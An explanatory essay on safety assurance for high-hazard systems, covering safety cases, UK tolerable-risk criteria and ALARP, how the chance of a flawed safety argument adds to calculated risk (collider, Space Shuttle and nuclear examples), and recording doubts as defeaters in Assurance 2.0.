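# Residual uncertainty and complacency in the safety assurance of high-hazard systems

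## What does safety assurance establish, and what does it leave uncertain?

Safety assurance is the work of giving justified confidence that a system is safe enough to operate. Engineers and operators do most of it, and a regulator usually checks the result before a nuclear power station starts up, an aircraft type carries passengers or a chemical works opens near a town. The work ends in a judgement that can be wrong, because the people making it may have misread a test, trusted a poor model or never considered the thing that later fails. Engineers have long had to decide how to allow for that possibility, and the problem arises again with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

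### Hazard and risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, distinguishes between "hazard" and "risk", which everyday speech treats as the same. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) defines a hazard as the potential for harm in a thing's nature, and a risk as the chance that the hazard will harm someone or something of value in a stated way. A tank of petrol is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on how sound the tank is, what might ignite the vapour and who lives nearby. A statement of risk therefore needs both a likelihood and an effect. For example, HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* puts a worker's chance of a fatal accident at work in Great Britain at less than one in 100,000 a year.

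A high-hazard system is one whose failure could kill many people or ruin a large area, however rarely it fails. Its risk may still be low, as with a modern airliner. Safety assurance is difficult when accidents are so rare that operators can learn little from them.

### The safety case

In many high-hazard industries, the operator makes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, reproduced in its online safety manual, requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" (ASEMS, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, 2024). A safety case covers only the stated use and setting, so a case for a machine on a hospital ward gives no assurance about the same machine in a helicopter.

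A skeleton small enough to take in at a glance comes from Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, who illustrate their method with a hypothetical drug infusion pump, a device that feeds medicine into a patient's vein. With two hazards and some evidence invented for the purpose, a case for such a pump might look like this:

- **Top claim:** the pump is acceptably safe to use on a hospital ward.
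  - **Sub-claim:** the pump will not deliver a dangerous overdose. *Evidence:* bench tests in which engineers made the motor run too fast and a separate limiter stopped it every time.
  - **Sub-claim:** the pump will not push air into the vein. *Evidence:* tests of the bubble detector with bubbles of known size.
- **Assumption:** the engineers have identified every hazard, and identified it correctly.

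The evidence may be worse than it looks. Hawkins and colleagues list ways in which testing can mislead: the test cases miss part of the safety requirements, the testers depart from the procedure or unknowingly test a different version of the software, or the results are corrupted before analysis. The step from the sub-claims to the top claim may also be weak, because arguments of this kind are mostly inductive, so true sub-claims make the top claim probable but don't prove it. Finally, the assumption may be false. If the pump can stop without sounding an alarm, a patient who depends on the drug could get none, so the pump is unsafe even if both sub-claims are true and every test result is sound.

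Hawkins and colleagues use the term "assurance deficit" for any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence, and they assume every real safety case has some. Engineers who look for these gaps record them as defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or the support for it.

A nuclear safety case has the same structure on a far larger scale. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, requires one from every licensed operator. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft of its guidance for inspectors, states that the case must also identify the operating limits, procedures, inspections and training on which safety depends. ONR warns that producing a safety case does not by itself make an installation safe, since people still have to do what the case requires.

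### How safe is safe enough?

No useful system is free of risk, so someone has to decide how much to tolerate. HSE published its first answer, for nuclear power, in February 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. It later extended the approach to all kinds of work.

HSE divides risks into three regions. It regards the highest risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons, and the lowest as broadly acceptable, because they resemble risks that people consider trivial in daily life. It calls those in between tolerable, meaning that people will live with them for the sake of a benefit, in the confidence that someone is controlling them properly. People can tolerate a risk without liking it, and some may object to it.

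| Yearly risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | HSE |
| Death of a member of the public who bears the risk for society's benefit | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | HSE |
| A single accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | no figure | HSE |
| Death of any one person from radiation after a nuclear accident | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | ONR (draft) |
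| Nuclear accidents at one site that kill 100 or more through radiation, at once or eventually | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | ONR (draft) |

These figures look more exact than they are. The 50-death criterion comes from one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk from the local industrial installations just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. HSE cautions that the figure may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The upper limits are not absolute either. ONR would let an old plant run above its limit for a time if the operator could show that no reasonably practicable improvement was available in the short term and had a plan to reduce the risk.

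The limits on individual risk also seldom require industries to reduce risk further, because most are already well below them. About one construction worker in 21,000 died at work in 1999/2000, against a limit of one in 1,000. Most of the pressure to reduce risk comes from a different rule, that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE traces the test to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about securing the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The Court of Appeal held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it, and that the greater the risk, the less the cost of those measures counts.

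The operator has to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth, so it cannot stop when cost and benefit are roughly equal. If a second bubble detector for the pump cost a few pounds and halved the chance of air in the vein, the maker would have to fit it even though the pump already met every numerical target. The maker could leave the detector out if it doubled the price of the pump and reduced the risk only slightly.

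HSE expects controls to meet established good practice as a minimum, whatever the risk estimate. This minimum is useful when the estimate may be wrong, because it does not depend on the estimate.

How cautiously to apply the ALARP rule has become a political question in Britain. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, written by an independent taskforce led by John Fingleton, found that both operators and regulators were too averse to risk in interpreting "reasonably practicable". It also criticised the habit of "layering caution upon caution" in managing nuclear waste. The taskforce wanted the UK government, rather than individual regulators, to define the national standard of tolerable risk. In a March 2026 statement, reproduced as Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), ministers promised an independent expert panel on how to interpret the framework.

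HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework. ONR consulted on its draft principles until 18 September 2026 and expected to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). The draft figures in the table may therefore still change. ONR has also issued new safety case guidance, which it says is meant to make arguments clearer and more proportionate without lowering standards, as World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reported. Part of the dispute is over how much allowance a safety case should make for doubt.

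### Residual risk and residual uncertainty

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards, assuming the analysis is right. Residual uncertainty is the doubt about whether the analysis is right. The two can differ greatly, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an airliner's makers claim that its flight controls will fail dangerously on one flight in a billion. Engineers call this figure the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails dangerously on one use. The residual risk would be very small. In a fleet that made ten million flights a year, there would be one such failure per century on average.

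The makers might have reached the figure of one in a billion by multiplying the failure rates of the aircraft's three flight computers. Any one of the computers can fly the aircraft, and each fails on about one flight in a thousand. The multiplication is valid only if the computers fail independently. If all three run the same software, and a fault in it stops all of them on one flight in a million, the true failure rate is about a thousand times the claimed one. The residual uncertainty is the chance that the makers have made this mistake or another, and the figure of one in a billion doesn't include it. A reviewer might reasonably put the chance of a serious mistake at one in a thousand. That is a million times the failure rate claimed in the safety case, though how much it adds to the risk depends on how serious the consequences of the mistake would be.

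In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) draw the same distinction for automated driving. They aim to keep residual risk at an acceptable level despite residual uncertainties, and to reduce those uncertainties too. They call doubt about the safety argument "assurance uncertainty". This includes doubt about whether the evidence is valid, the reasoning holds, the top claim was the right one to make, and the argument will stay valid as the system and its surroundings change.

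They also distinguish chance variation (aleatoric uncertainty) from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Research cannot predict which flight lightning will strike, because that is a matter of chance, but it can establish whether the fuel tank would withstand the strike, which engineers may not yet know. A failure rate such as one in a billion describes chance variation. Residual uncertainty is mostly lack of knowledge, so quoting a lower failure rate does not reduce it.

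Lack of knowledge comes in degrees. Engineers can express some doubts as a range of probabilities, but can describe others only as situations that might arise and for which they have no statistics. There are also hazards that nobody has thought of. Burton and McDermid argue that people can deal with these only through measures from outside the system and its existing assurance work, because those inside do not know that anything is missing. Under the automotive standard ISO 21448, engineers look for the conditions that expose a weakness in a vehicle and then argue that few such conditions remain undiscovered. According to Burton and McDermid, the standard gives no guidance on how few is acceptable, and some will inevitably remain in complex automated systems.

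British law also leaves this gap open. HSE expects employers to deal only with hazards they could reasonably foresee. It would be hard to ask for more, but this means an operator can fully meet its legal duty even if a hazard is missing from the list.

Regulators allow for uncertainty, mostly outside the main risk figure. ONR wants a safety case to identify its areas of uncertainty and offset them with conservatism, meaning deliberately pessimistic assumptions. When inspectors compare a risk with the limits, however, ONR prefers a best estimate, because the limits came from actual industrial figures. This makes the comparison fairer, but a well-founded estimate and a shaky one can be equally far below a limit, and an inspector has to read further to tell them apart. ONR partly addresses this by letting inspectors leave a very low risk alone only if the estimate is credible. Where the hazard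 is high or the risk is poorly understood, they may also concentrate on the hazard, which is usually easier to establish.

Pessimistic assumptions can offset only doubts that someone has identified. An extra allowance for weak steel does not protect against a hazard missing from the analysis. Defence in depth handles such hazards better because it uses several independent barriers, so that a later one holds if an earlier one fails. A containment building can hold in radioactive material released by an unforeseen fault, provided the same fault has not also breached the building.

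### Complacency, irreversible harm and what remains in dispute

People and organisations are complacent when they give a hazard less vigilance or effort than it warrants because they are confident that the system is safe. For example, a technician might initial a checklist without reading it, or a company might cut its inspection budget after ten years without an accident. Confidence alone is not complacency if they keep doing the necessary work. The low risk reported in a safety case depends on regular inspection, maintenance and training, so if staff relax because the reported risk is low, the report is no longer accurate.

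An outcome is irreversible if nobody can undo the harm at any acceptable cost, whatever they learn afterwards. This is separate from the size of the harm. A refinery fire may cost a billion pounds and still leave the owner able to rebuild everything, while a single death cannot be undone. It also matters who suffers the loss. After a crash, a regulator can ground the aircraft type and the makers can correct the fault, which helps later passengers but not the dead. Some harms would leave far less room for correction, and HSE concedes that there are no agreed weights for concerns including the fear of irreversibly affecting future generations.

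Specialists still disagree about whether approval should be provisional, so that it lapses or goes to review when its stated conditions change. The dispute persists because an approval that a regulator can withdraw in practice limits the damage from a mistaken judgement, but it also removes the certainty that operators want before they spend billions on a plant.

They also disagree about how much weight to give doubt when the possible outcome is a catastrophe. A small chance of error can outweigh a tiny calculated risk, but nobody can measure that chance well, and a rule that always assumed the worst would forbid many useful things.

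Monitoring instruments and safety statistics can reveal a weakening safeguard before an accident, but people who see normal readings for years can also come to believe there is nothing to look for.

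## How much does the chance of a flawed safety argument add to the risk?

In the airliner example, the makers claimed one dangerous failure in a billion flights, and a reviewer put the chance of a serious mistake at one in a thousand. If that mistake were a shared software fault that stopped all three flight computers on one flight in a million, the possibility of the fault would add a thousandth of a millionth, or one in a billion, to the estimated risk per flight, doubling it. If the fault stopped them on one flight in a thousand, it would add one in a million, making the risk about a thousand times the makers' figure.

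### The formula

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave this reasoning a general form. They were concerned with catastrophes that could kill a great many people, such as an asteroid impact, for which scientists often calculate very low probabilities. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs, and A that the argument for its improbability is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so the chance of catastrophe has two parts:

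P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. With a bar for "given", the sum becomes:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report can give only the first factor, P(X|A), because its authors calculate it assuming that their argument holds. They can allow for one step failing by offering an alternative to it, but they cannot use the same argument to allow fully for the whole argument failing.

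Suppose the report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues then assume a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. The same doubts would hardly change a reported risk of one in ten, so they matter when the calculated risk is tiny. Even then, they are worth investigating only when the stakes are high. Ord and colleagues would investigate an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths, but not of a house fire.

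The hardest quantity to judge is P(X|not A). A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so this probability has to average over errors that don't affect the conclusion as well as errors that overturn it. One way to estimate it is to ask what risk a well-informed person would have assigned without the safety report.

### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts commonly separate doubt about a model from doubt about its parameters, the numbers they feed into it. Ord and colleagues find this too crude because it leaves out arithmetic mistakes and failures of the underlying science. They divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. In an estimate of the chance of an asteroid impact, the theory is a theory of gravity. The model contains the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies, along with decisions such as whether to include the other planets.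 The calculation uses the theory and model to work out the chance of impact. The theory and model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question being asked.

If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, then:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

With 99% confidence in each, the chance that the whole argument is sound is about 97%. The formula treats calculation errors as independent of the other two kinds, which may be too generous. Ord and colleagues warn that people who want a particular answer tend to reach it. An analyst who hopes to find a system safe might choose a favourable model and then stop checking the calculation once it gives a low risk.

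They give a historical case of each kind of error:

- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew of radioactivity, which supplies additional heat.
- **Model:** the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left out the contribution of lithium-7. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
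- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Pessimistic parameters would not have helped in any of these cases. The Castle Bravo model, for instance, had no parameter for lithium-7.

Ord and colleagues use evidence from other fields to gauge how often errors occur. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about one paper in 16,000, but one statistical study estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff make dose errors in roughly 1–2% of drug administrations, from which they infer that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is not an unreasonable rate for risk analysts. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical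 results were wrong.

These figures are weak proxies for the chance that a safety argument is flawed. Most of the errors in the journal sample came from rounding and transcription, which need not overturn a paper's conclusion, and a safety report for a dangerous machine may get more checking than an ordinary paper. On the other hand, many seriously flawed papers are never retracted. The figures make a one-in-a-billion chance of a flawed argument look absurd, but they do not show whether the chance is one in 100 or one in 10,000.

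### The collider reports

Ord and colleagues tested their method on two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) near New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. Critics feared that collisions might create a black hole, or a hypothetical "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. The physicists' main answer was that the Moon and the stars have long survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays, many of them more violent.

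For RHIC, one team used this argument to put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

The argument did turn out to have a gap. In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because anyone able to look at the evidence must live on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year. Experts had missed an important flaw, so P(not A) was not negligible. But the corrected upper bound on the risk was lower than the original one, so correcting the flaw revealed no hidden danger.

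The safety argument for the LHC changed more often. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017), a study of how courts might handle such cases, traces its history. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC could, under certain assumptions. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a predicted effect that no experiment had confirmed. After a pioneer of the theory cast doubt on it in 2004, CERN commissioned further work, which Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published in 2008.

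Giddings and Mangano argued in three stages that small black holes made in a collider would not be dangerous. First, several physical theories imply that such black holes decay rapidly. Second, if they did not decay, those made in a collider could be dangerous even though those made by cosmic rays are harmless, but only if they could quickly shed their electric charge, and present physics suggests that they could not. Third, if they did not decay and did shed their charge quickly, they would either grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's natural lifetime or have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still observe. Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each stage covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails.

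Ord and colleagues still thought the case incomplete. Giddings and Mangano had given no probability of disaster, so Ord and colleagues worked backwards from a limit on expected deaths. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, the chance of disaster would have to be below 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no substantive argument for a figure that low and concluded that Giddings and Mangano's report should not be the final word.

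The conclusion depends far more on the 0.15% than on the limit of 1,000 deaths, which was only an illustration. Even if the safety argument were flawed, the collider would be dangerous only if it made black holes that were stable, neutral and fast-growing. Someone who thinks each of these conditions unlikely could defend a figure well below 0.15%, though the physics might be mistaken on these same points.

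Johnson takes a harsher view, concluding that the chance of a flawed assessment accounts for most of the upper bound on the risk. He takes his error rate, one in ten or one in 100, from published research. The bound would be as high as one in ten only if a flaw in the assessment made disaster certain, and Johnson accepts that a flaw would not make the collider dangerous. He also warns that the public may mistake an upper bound for an estimate. A bound of one in a billion means that the risk is at most one in a billion and may be far lower.

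### The version for engineers

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply similar reasoning to ordinary engineering, for example to one flight of a newly certified aircraft type. They name the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as reminders that a careful assessment can be badly wrong. Their version has three quantities:

- q_L is the claimed probability of failure on demand, the highest value that the safety case allows.
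- p_L is the assessor's confidence that this claim is true.
- q_H is the worst probability of failure that the assessor considers credible if the claim is false.

The chance of an accident on the next flight is then at most:

p_L × q_L + (1 − p_L) × q_H

Take a claim of one in a billion, 99% confidence in it, and a worst case of one in a thousand:

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The bound is one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. If the makers lowered their claim to one in a trillion, with the same 99% confidence, the bound would fall by about 0.01%. Raising confidence in the original claim from 99% to 99.9% would cut the bound tenfold. Once the claimed failure rate is very low, therefore, lowering it further is much less useful than doing more to establish whether the claim is true.

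Bishop and colleagues' formula resembles that of Ord and colleagues, but it uses the probability that the claim is true, whereas P(A) is the probability that the argument for the claim is sound. These probabilities are not interchangeable, because an unsound argument can support a true claim. Bishop and colleagues' result is also an upper bound. An assessor who cannot rule out certain failure must set q_H at one, and with 99% confidence in the claim, the bound becomes one in 100.

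A bound of one in 100,000 combines a 99% chance that the aircraft is at least as safe as its makers claim with a 1% chance that it may be as bad as one failure in a thousand flights. It is not a forecast of one crash in every 100,000 flights. If the aircraft is that bad, failures would probably appear early, so the bound changes as flights accumulate.

### The Space Shuttle

Bishop and colleagues offer these values as examples and want companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong, and how badly. A rough version of such a study is possible for the Space Shuttle, because several groups estimated its risk and NASA later recalculated it using 30 years' experience.

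In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the 1986 Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the lower ones. At one in 100,000, NASA would expect to lose one Shuttle in 300 years of daily launches. Feynman also observed that no practical number of tests could have established a probability that small.

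Other accounts differ on what NASA believed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, the agency's director of Shuttle operations said the estimate before Challenger was one in 10,000. Wall (2026), in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*, quotes NASA's Inspector General as reporting that Shuttle managers thought the risk was one in 100.

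*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) calculated the risk of earlier shuttle flights using NASA's risk model from near the end of the programme, which included the lessons of the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The result for the first flight was one in 12, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays slightly different figures from the newspaper *Florida Today*.

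| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Source |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | Feynman |
| NASA before Challenger | 1 in 10,000 | Los Angeles Times |
| Shuttle managers | 1 in 100 | Wall |
| Working engineers | about 1 in 100 | Feynman |
| Study for NASA just after Challenger | 1 in 78 | Los Angeles Times |
| In hindsight, first flight | 1 in 12 | Benjamin and colleagues |
| In hindsight, first nine flights | 1 in 9 | Pearlman |
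| In hindsight, next 16 flights | 1 in 10 | Pearlman |

Managers were wrong by a factor of about ten or about 10,000, depending on which account of their beliefs is right. Even the engineers seem to have been too optimistic by a factor of about ten. The larger error is weak evidence about formal risk analysis, however, because NASA had not done one for the whole vehicle. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* records that the assessments made during design and operation were qualitative at that level, with numbers only for particular subsystems.

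The hindsight figures also come from a model and may be wrong. At the rates Pearlman gives, NASA should have expected two or three losses in the first 25 flights. It had one, Challenger, on the 25th. The probability of one loss or none at those rates is about a quarter, so the record is compatible with them but doesn't confirm them. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in every 68 flights.

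Benjamin and colleagues asked a narrower question that is more useful for the formulas. They wanted to know how wrong a detailed risk analysis would have been if NASA had done one at the time. They removed from the hindsight model what engineers had learned from the two accidents, mainly about debris striking the vehicle during ascent and failures of the solid rocket motors. Just before Challenger's last flight, the full risk was about five times what such an analysis would have shown, and by the 87th flight it was about three times.

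They estimated the same factor for older rockets from their launch records. It was about ten for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, which engineers built under extreme time pressure, about three for the American Atlas, and close to one for the American Delta. Delta's designers had started from Thor, an earlier rocket that failed in five of its first ten launches, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

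A rocket's estimated failure rate also depends on which rockets it is compared with. Feynman cites 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25, but this includes the first flights of new designs, when engineers were still finding basic errors. NASA faced the same problem in March 2026 before Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon on a rocket that had flown once. Wall reports that John Honeycutt, the mission management chair, said new rockets had failed on about half their first flights, and that a crewed programme with regular launches might expect one failure in 50 by its second or third. Artemis, with about three and a half years between flights, belonged to neither group, and NASA declined to give a number.

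### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear reactors have a longer operating record but hardly more accidents. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first full modern risk analysis of a nuclear plant. It estimated that a US commercial reactor had a one in 20,000 chance of a core melt per year of operation. Benjamin and colleagues compared this with the worldwide record of three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

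The ratio depends on how one counts. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one in 2,000, or ten times the prediction. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five in 15,000, nearly seven times the prediction. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a risk that analysts already knew about, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to what the study predicted. Including Chernobyl in any of these counts is questionable because the study was about American reactors and Chernobyl's was Soviet.

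Three accidents are also too few to show how far off the study was. If the prediction of one in 20,000 had been exactly right for every reactor, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. The record is evidence that the study was too optimistic, but not of by how much. *Of disasters and dragon kings*, a 2015 statistical analysis of nuclear incidents and accidents by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, gets more data by including lesser events. The analyst must still decide which incidents to include, and also how much a minor one reveals about the chance of a meltdown.

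### Multiplying the risk or adding to it

Based on this history, Benjamin and colleagues recommend adding a margin to the calculated risk of a new system. The margin is about equal to the calculated risk if the developers are under little time pressure and use familiar technology. It rises to about four times the calculated risk for a hurried project with new technology and a hierarchical management that treats cost or schedule as at least as important as safety, and to as much as nine times under extreme pressure. They recommend no margin for a system that has completed at least 125 flights or other operating cycles and whose risk has levelled off.

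For a claimed failure rate of one in a billion, the largest margin raises the risk to one in 100 million. In the worked example above, the formula of Bishop and colleagues raised it to one in 100,000, which is a thousand times higher. Lowering the claimed rate always lowers the risk when a margin is used, but soon makes no difference under the formula.

Benjamin and colleagues multiply the calculated risk because engineers who deal with a known risk often reduce unknown ones as well. After the Columbia accident, for instance, NASA began to inspect the Shuttle in orbit for damage from foam, which also protected crews against damage from tiny meteoroids. The researchers concede that this works only when the remedy is general. Their evidence comes from systems with calculated risks between roughly one in ten and one in 20,000, and nobody has a comparable record for claims of one in a billion.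 At that level the multiplier is an extrapolation, while the additive formula depends on a worst case that the assessor has to choose.

### Does doubt cut both ways?

Ord and colleagues accept the general objection that a flawed argument might have overstated the risk, but they reject it for very low estimates, because almost any other value would be higher. The objection fails even if the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose a report gives a risk of one in a billion, and the true risk is equally likely to be a thousand times higher or a thousand times lower. The average of one in a million and one in a trillion is about one in two million, which is 500 times the reported figure.

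The reply is weaker when the report gives a deliberately pessimistic upper bound on the risk. If the report overstates the risk at several steps, the true risk could still be below that bound despite a mistake elsewhere, unless the report omits something as important as lithium-7.

### Are the numbers invented?

The added risk depends largely on two estimates, the chance that the safety argument is flawed and the chance of catastrophe if it is. Someone who puts the first at one in 10,000 and the second at one in a million raises a reported risk of one in a billion by only 10%. Someone who puts both at one in 100 raises it to about one in 10,000. Their totals differ by a factor of nearly 100,000, even though they use the same formula.

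Ord and colleagues call their collider figures illustrative and rely on a robustness test. In their main example, a reader who is 90% sure that the whole method is mistaken, and that one should take reports at face value, should still take a weighted average of the two answers. The result, 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, is about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. Doubt about the method therefore does not remove its effect, but the example still depends on the two guesses of one in a thousand.

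The objection is therefore a valid reason not to present one in a million as the corrected risk. But it does not support the original figure of one in a billion, because accepting that figure means assuming that the second term is zero or close to it, and there is seldom any evidence for that either.

### Can any argument be enough?

Some critics told Ord and colleagues that their reasoning about flawed arguments would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel out. This reply depends on distinguishing plausible mechanisms from fanciful ones. Johnson complains that defenders of the LHC blurred that distinction when they compared the black-hole worry to a tiny quantum chance that the collider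 would produce dragons. The collider's critics had a specific mechanism in mind, which published theory allowed.

The chance of a flaw can be above zero, as long as that chance multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is small enough for the stakes. A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the risk. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is also one in a thousand, the possibility of flaws adds only one in a billion to the risk.

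The benefit shrinks quickly if the arguments share a weakness, as the airliner's flight computers did. If the second argument fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000, and the doubt adds one in ten million to the risk. Repeating a calculation guards against arithmetic errors but not against a wrong model. Guarding against that requires a different model or, better, a different theory. Who assesses the risk also matters. Johnson notes that all five members of the group CERN set up in 2007 to assess the LHC's safety came from its own Theory Division. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk objectively and another try to show that the danger is real, with the two teams criticising each other in turn.

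Engineers can get some of the same benefit from what Bishop and colleagues call fallback claims, which are weaker claims that may still hold if the main one fails. In their example, an assessor with 99% confidence in a failure rate of one in a billion assumed a rate of one in a thousand otherwise. Suppose separate evidence, perhaps about a backup system, gave the assessor 90% confidence that the rate would be no worse than one in 100,000 even if the main claim were false. The bound would then be:

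0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × (0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

That is about a tenth of the earlier bound, and the makers would have achieved it without changing their claim of one in a billion.

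## How should remaining doubts be recorded and guarded against?

To find flaws in a safety argument, engineers need a record of particular doubts and what they did about each one. An overall estimate, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, does not help them find the flaw. Assurance 2.0 is one of the most developed methods for keeping such a record. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, published an outline in 2020 and have revised it several times since.

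### Stating the claim

In an ordinary safety case, true sub-claims usually make the claim above them only probable. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want each step to be deductive where possible, so that the claim must be true if everything beneath it is. The infusion pump case described earlier meets this standard only if its engineers add a "side-claim" that overdose and air in the vein are the only hazards. They must then support the side-claim, perhaps with a record showing that they diligently applied an accepted method of hazard analysis. They could still have missed a hazard, but a reviewer can now see how much the case depends on that analysis.

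Bloomfield and Rushby also separate a claim about what the engineers measured from a claim about what the measurement means. Suppose a report records that a system passed 1,000 tests. Almost any system will do so eventually if failures along the way are ignored, so the measured claim should be that it passed 1,000 tests in succession and failed no others. The useful claim is about reliability, for instance that the system's probability of failure on demand is below a stated figure. To get from the first claim to the second, the engineers need a theory of statistical testing and must show that it applies to their tests.

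Evidence should also be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby describe several measures of this, including one that the mathematician I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking. For a claim C and evidence E, it is:

log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)]

If a pump with a faulty limiter would pass the bench tests as often as a pump with a sound one, the likelihood ratio is one and its logarithm is zero. Passing the tests is then no evidence that the limiter is sound, however often the engineers repeat them. Even good tests add less with repetition, because after many passes another is expected. Different evidence, such as an analysis of the software's code, would add more.

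### Searching for defeaters

Once the argument is in place, anyone reviewing it can attach a doubt to any part, even a doubt as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". The engineers investigate and either dismiss the doubt or refine it into a specific defeater. Until they have dealt with it, they must treat the affected claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case.

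A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim. If the pump's motor runs too fast in a bench test and the limiter does not stop it, the claim that the pump will not deliver a dangerous overdose is seriously in doubt, and the engineers will probably have to redesign the limiter.

An undercutting defeater undermines only the support for a claim. Suppose the technician finds instead that the testers used an earlier version of the pump's software. The pump may be safe, but the tests are no longer a good reason to think so. The engineers can answer this defeater by repeating the tests on the current version, without changing the pump. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example in which engineers had checked their method of judging test results only against a previous version of the system. The requirements had changed slightly since then, so the check was no evidence that the method could judge results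 against the new requirements.

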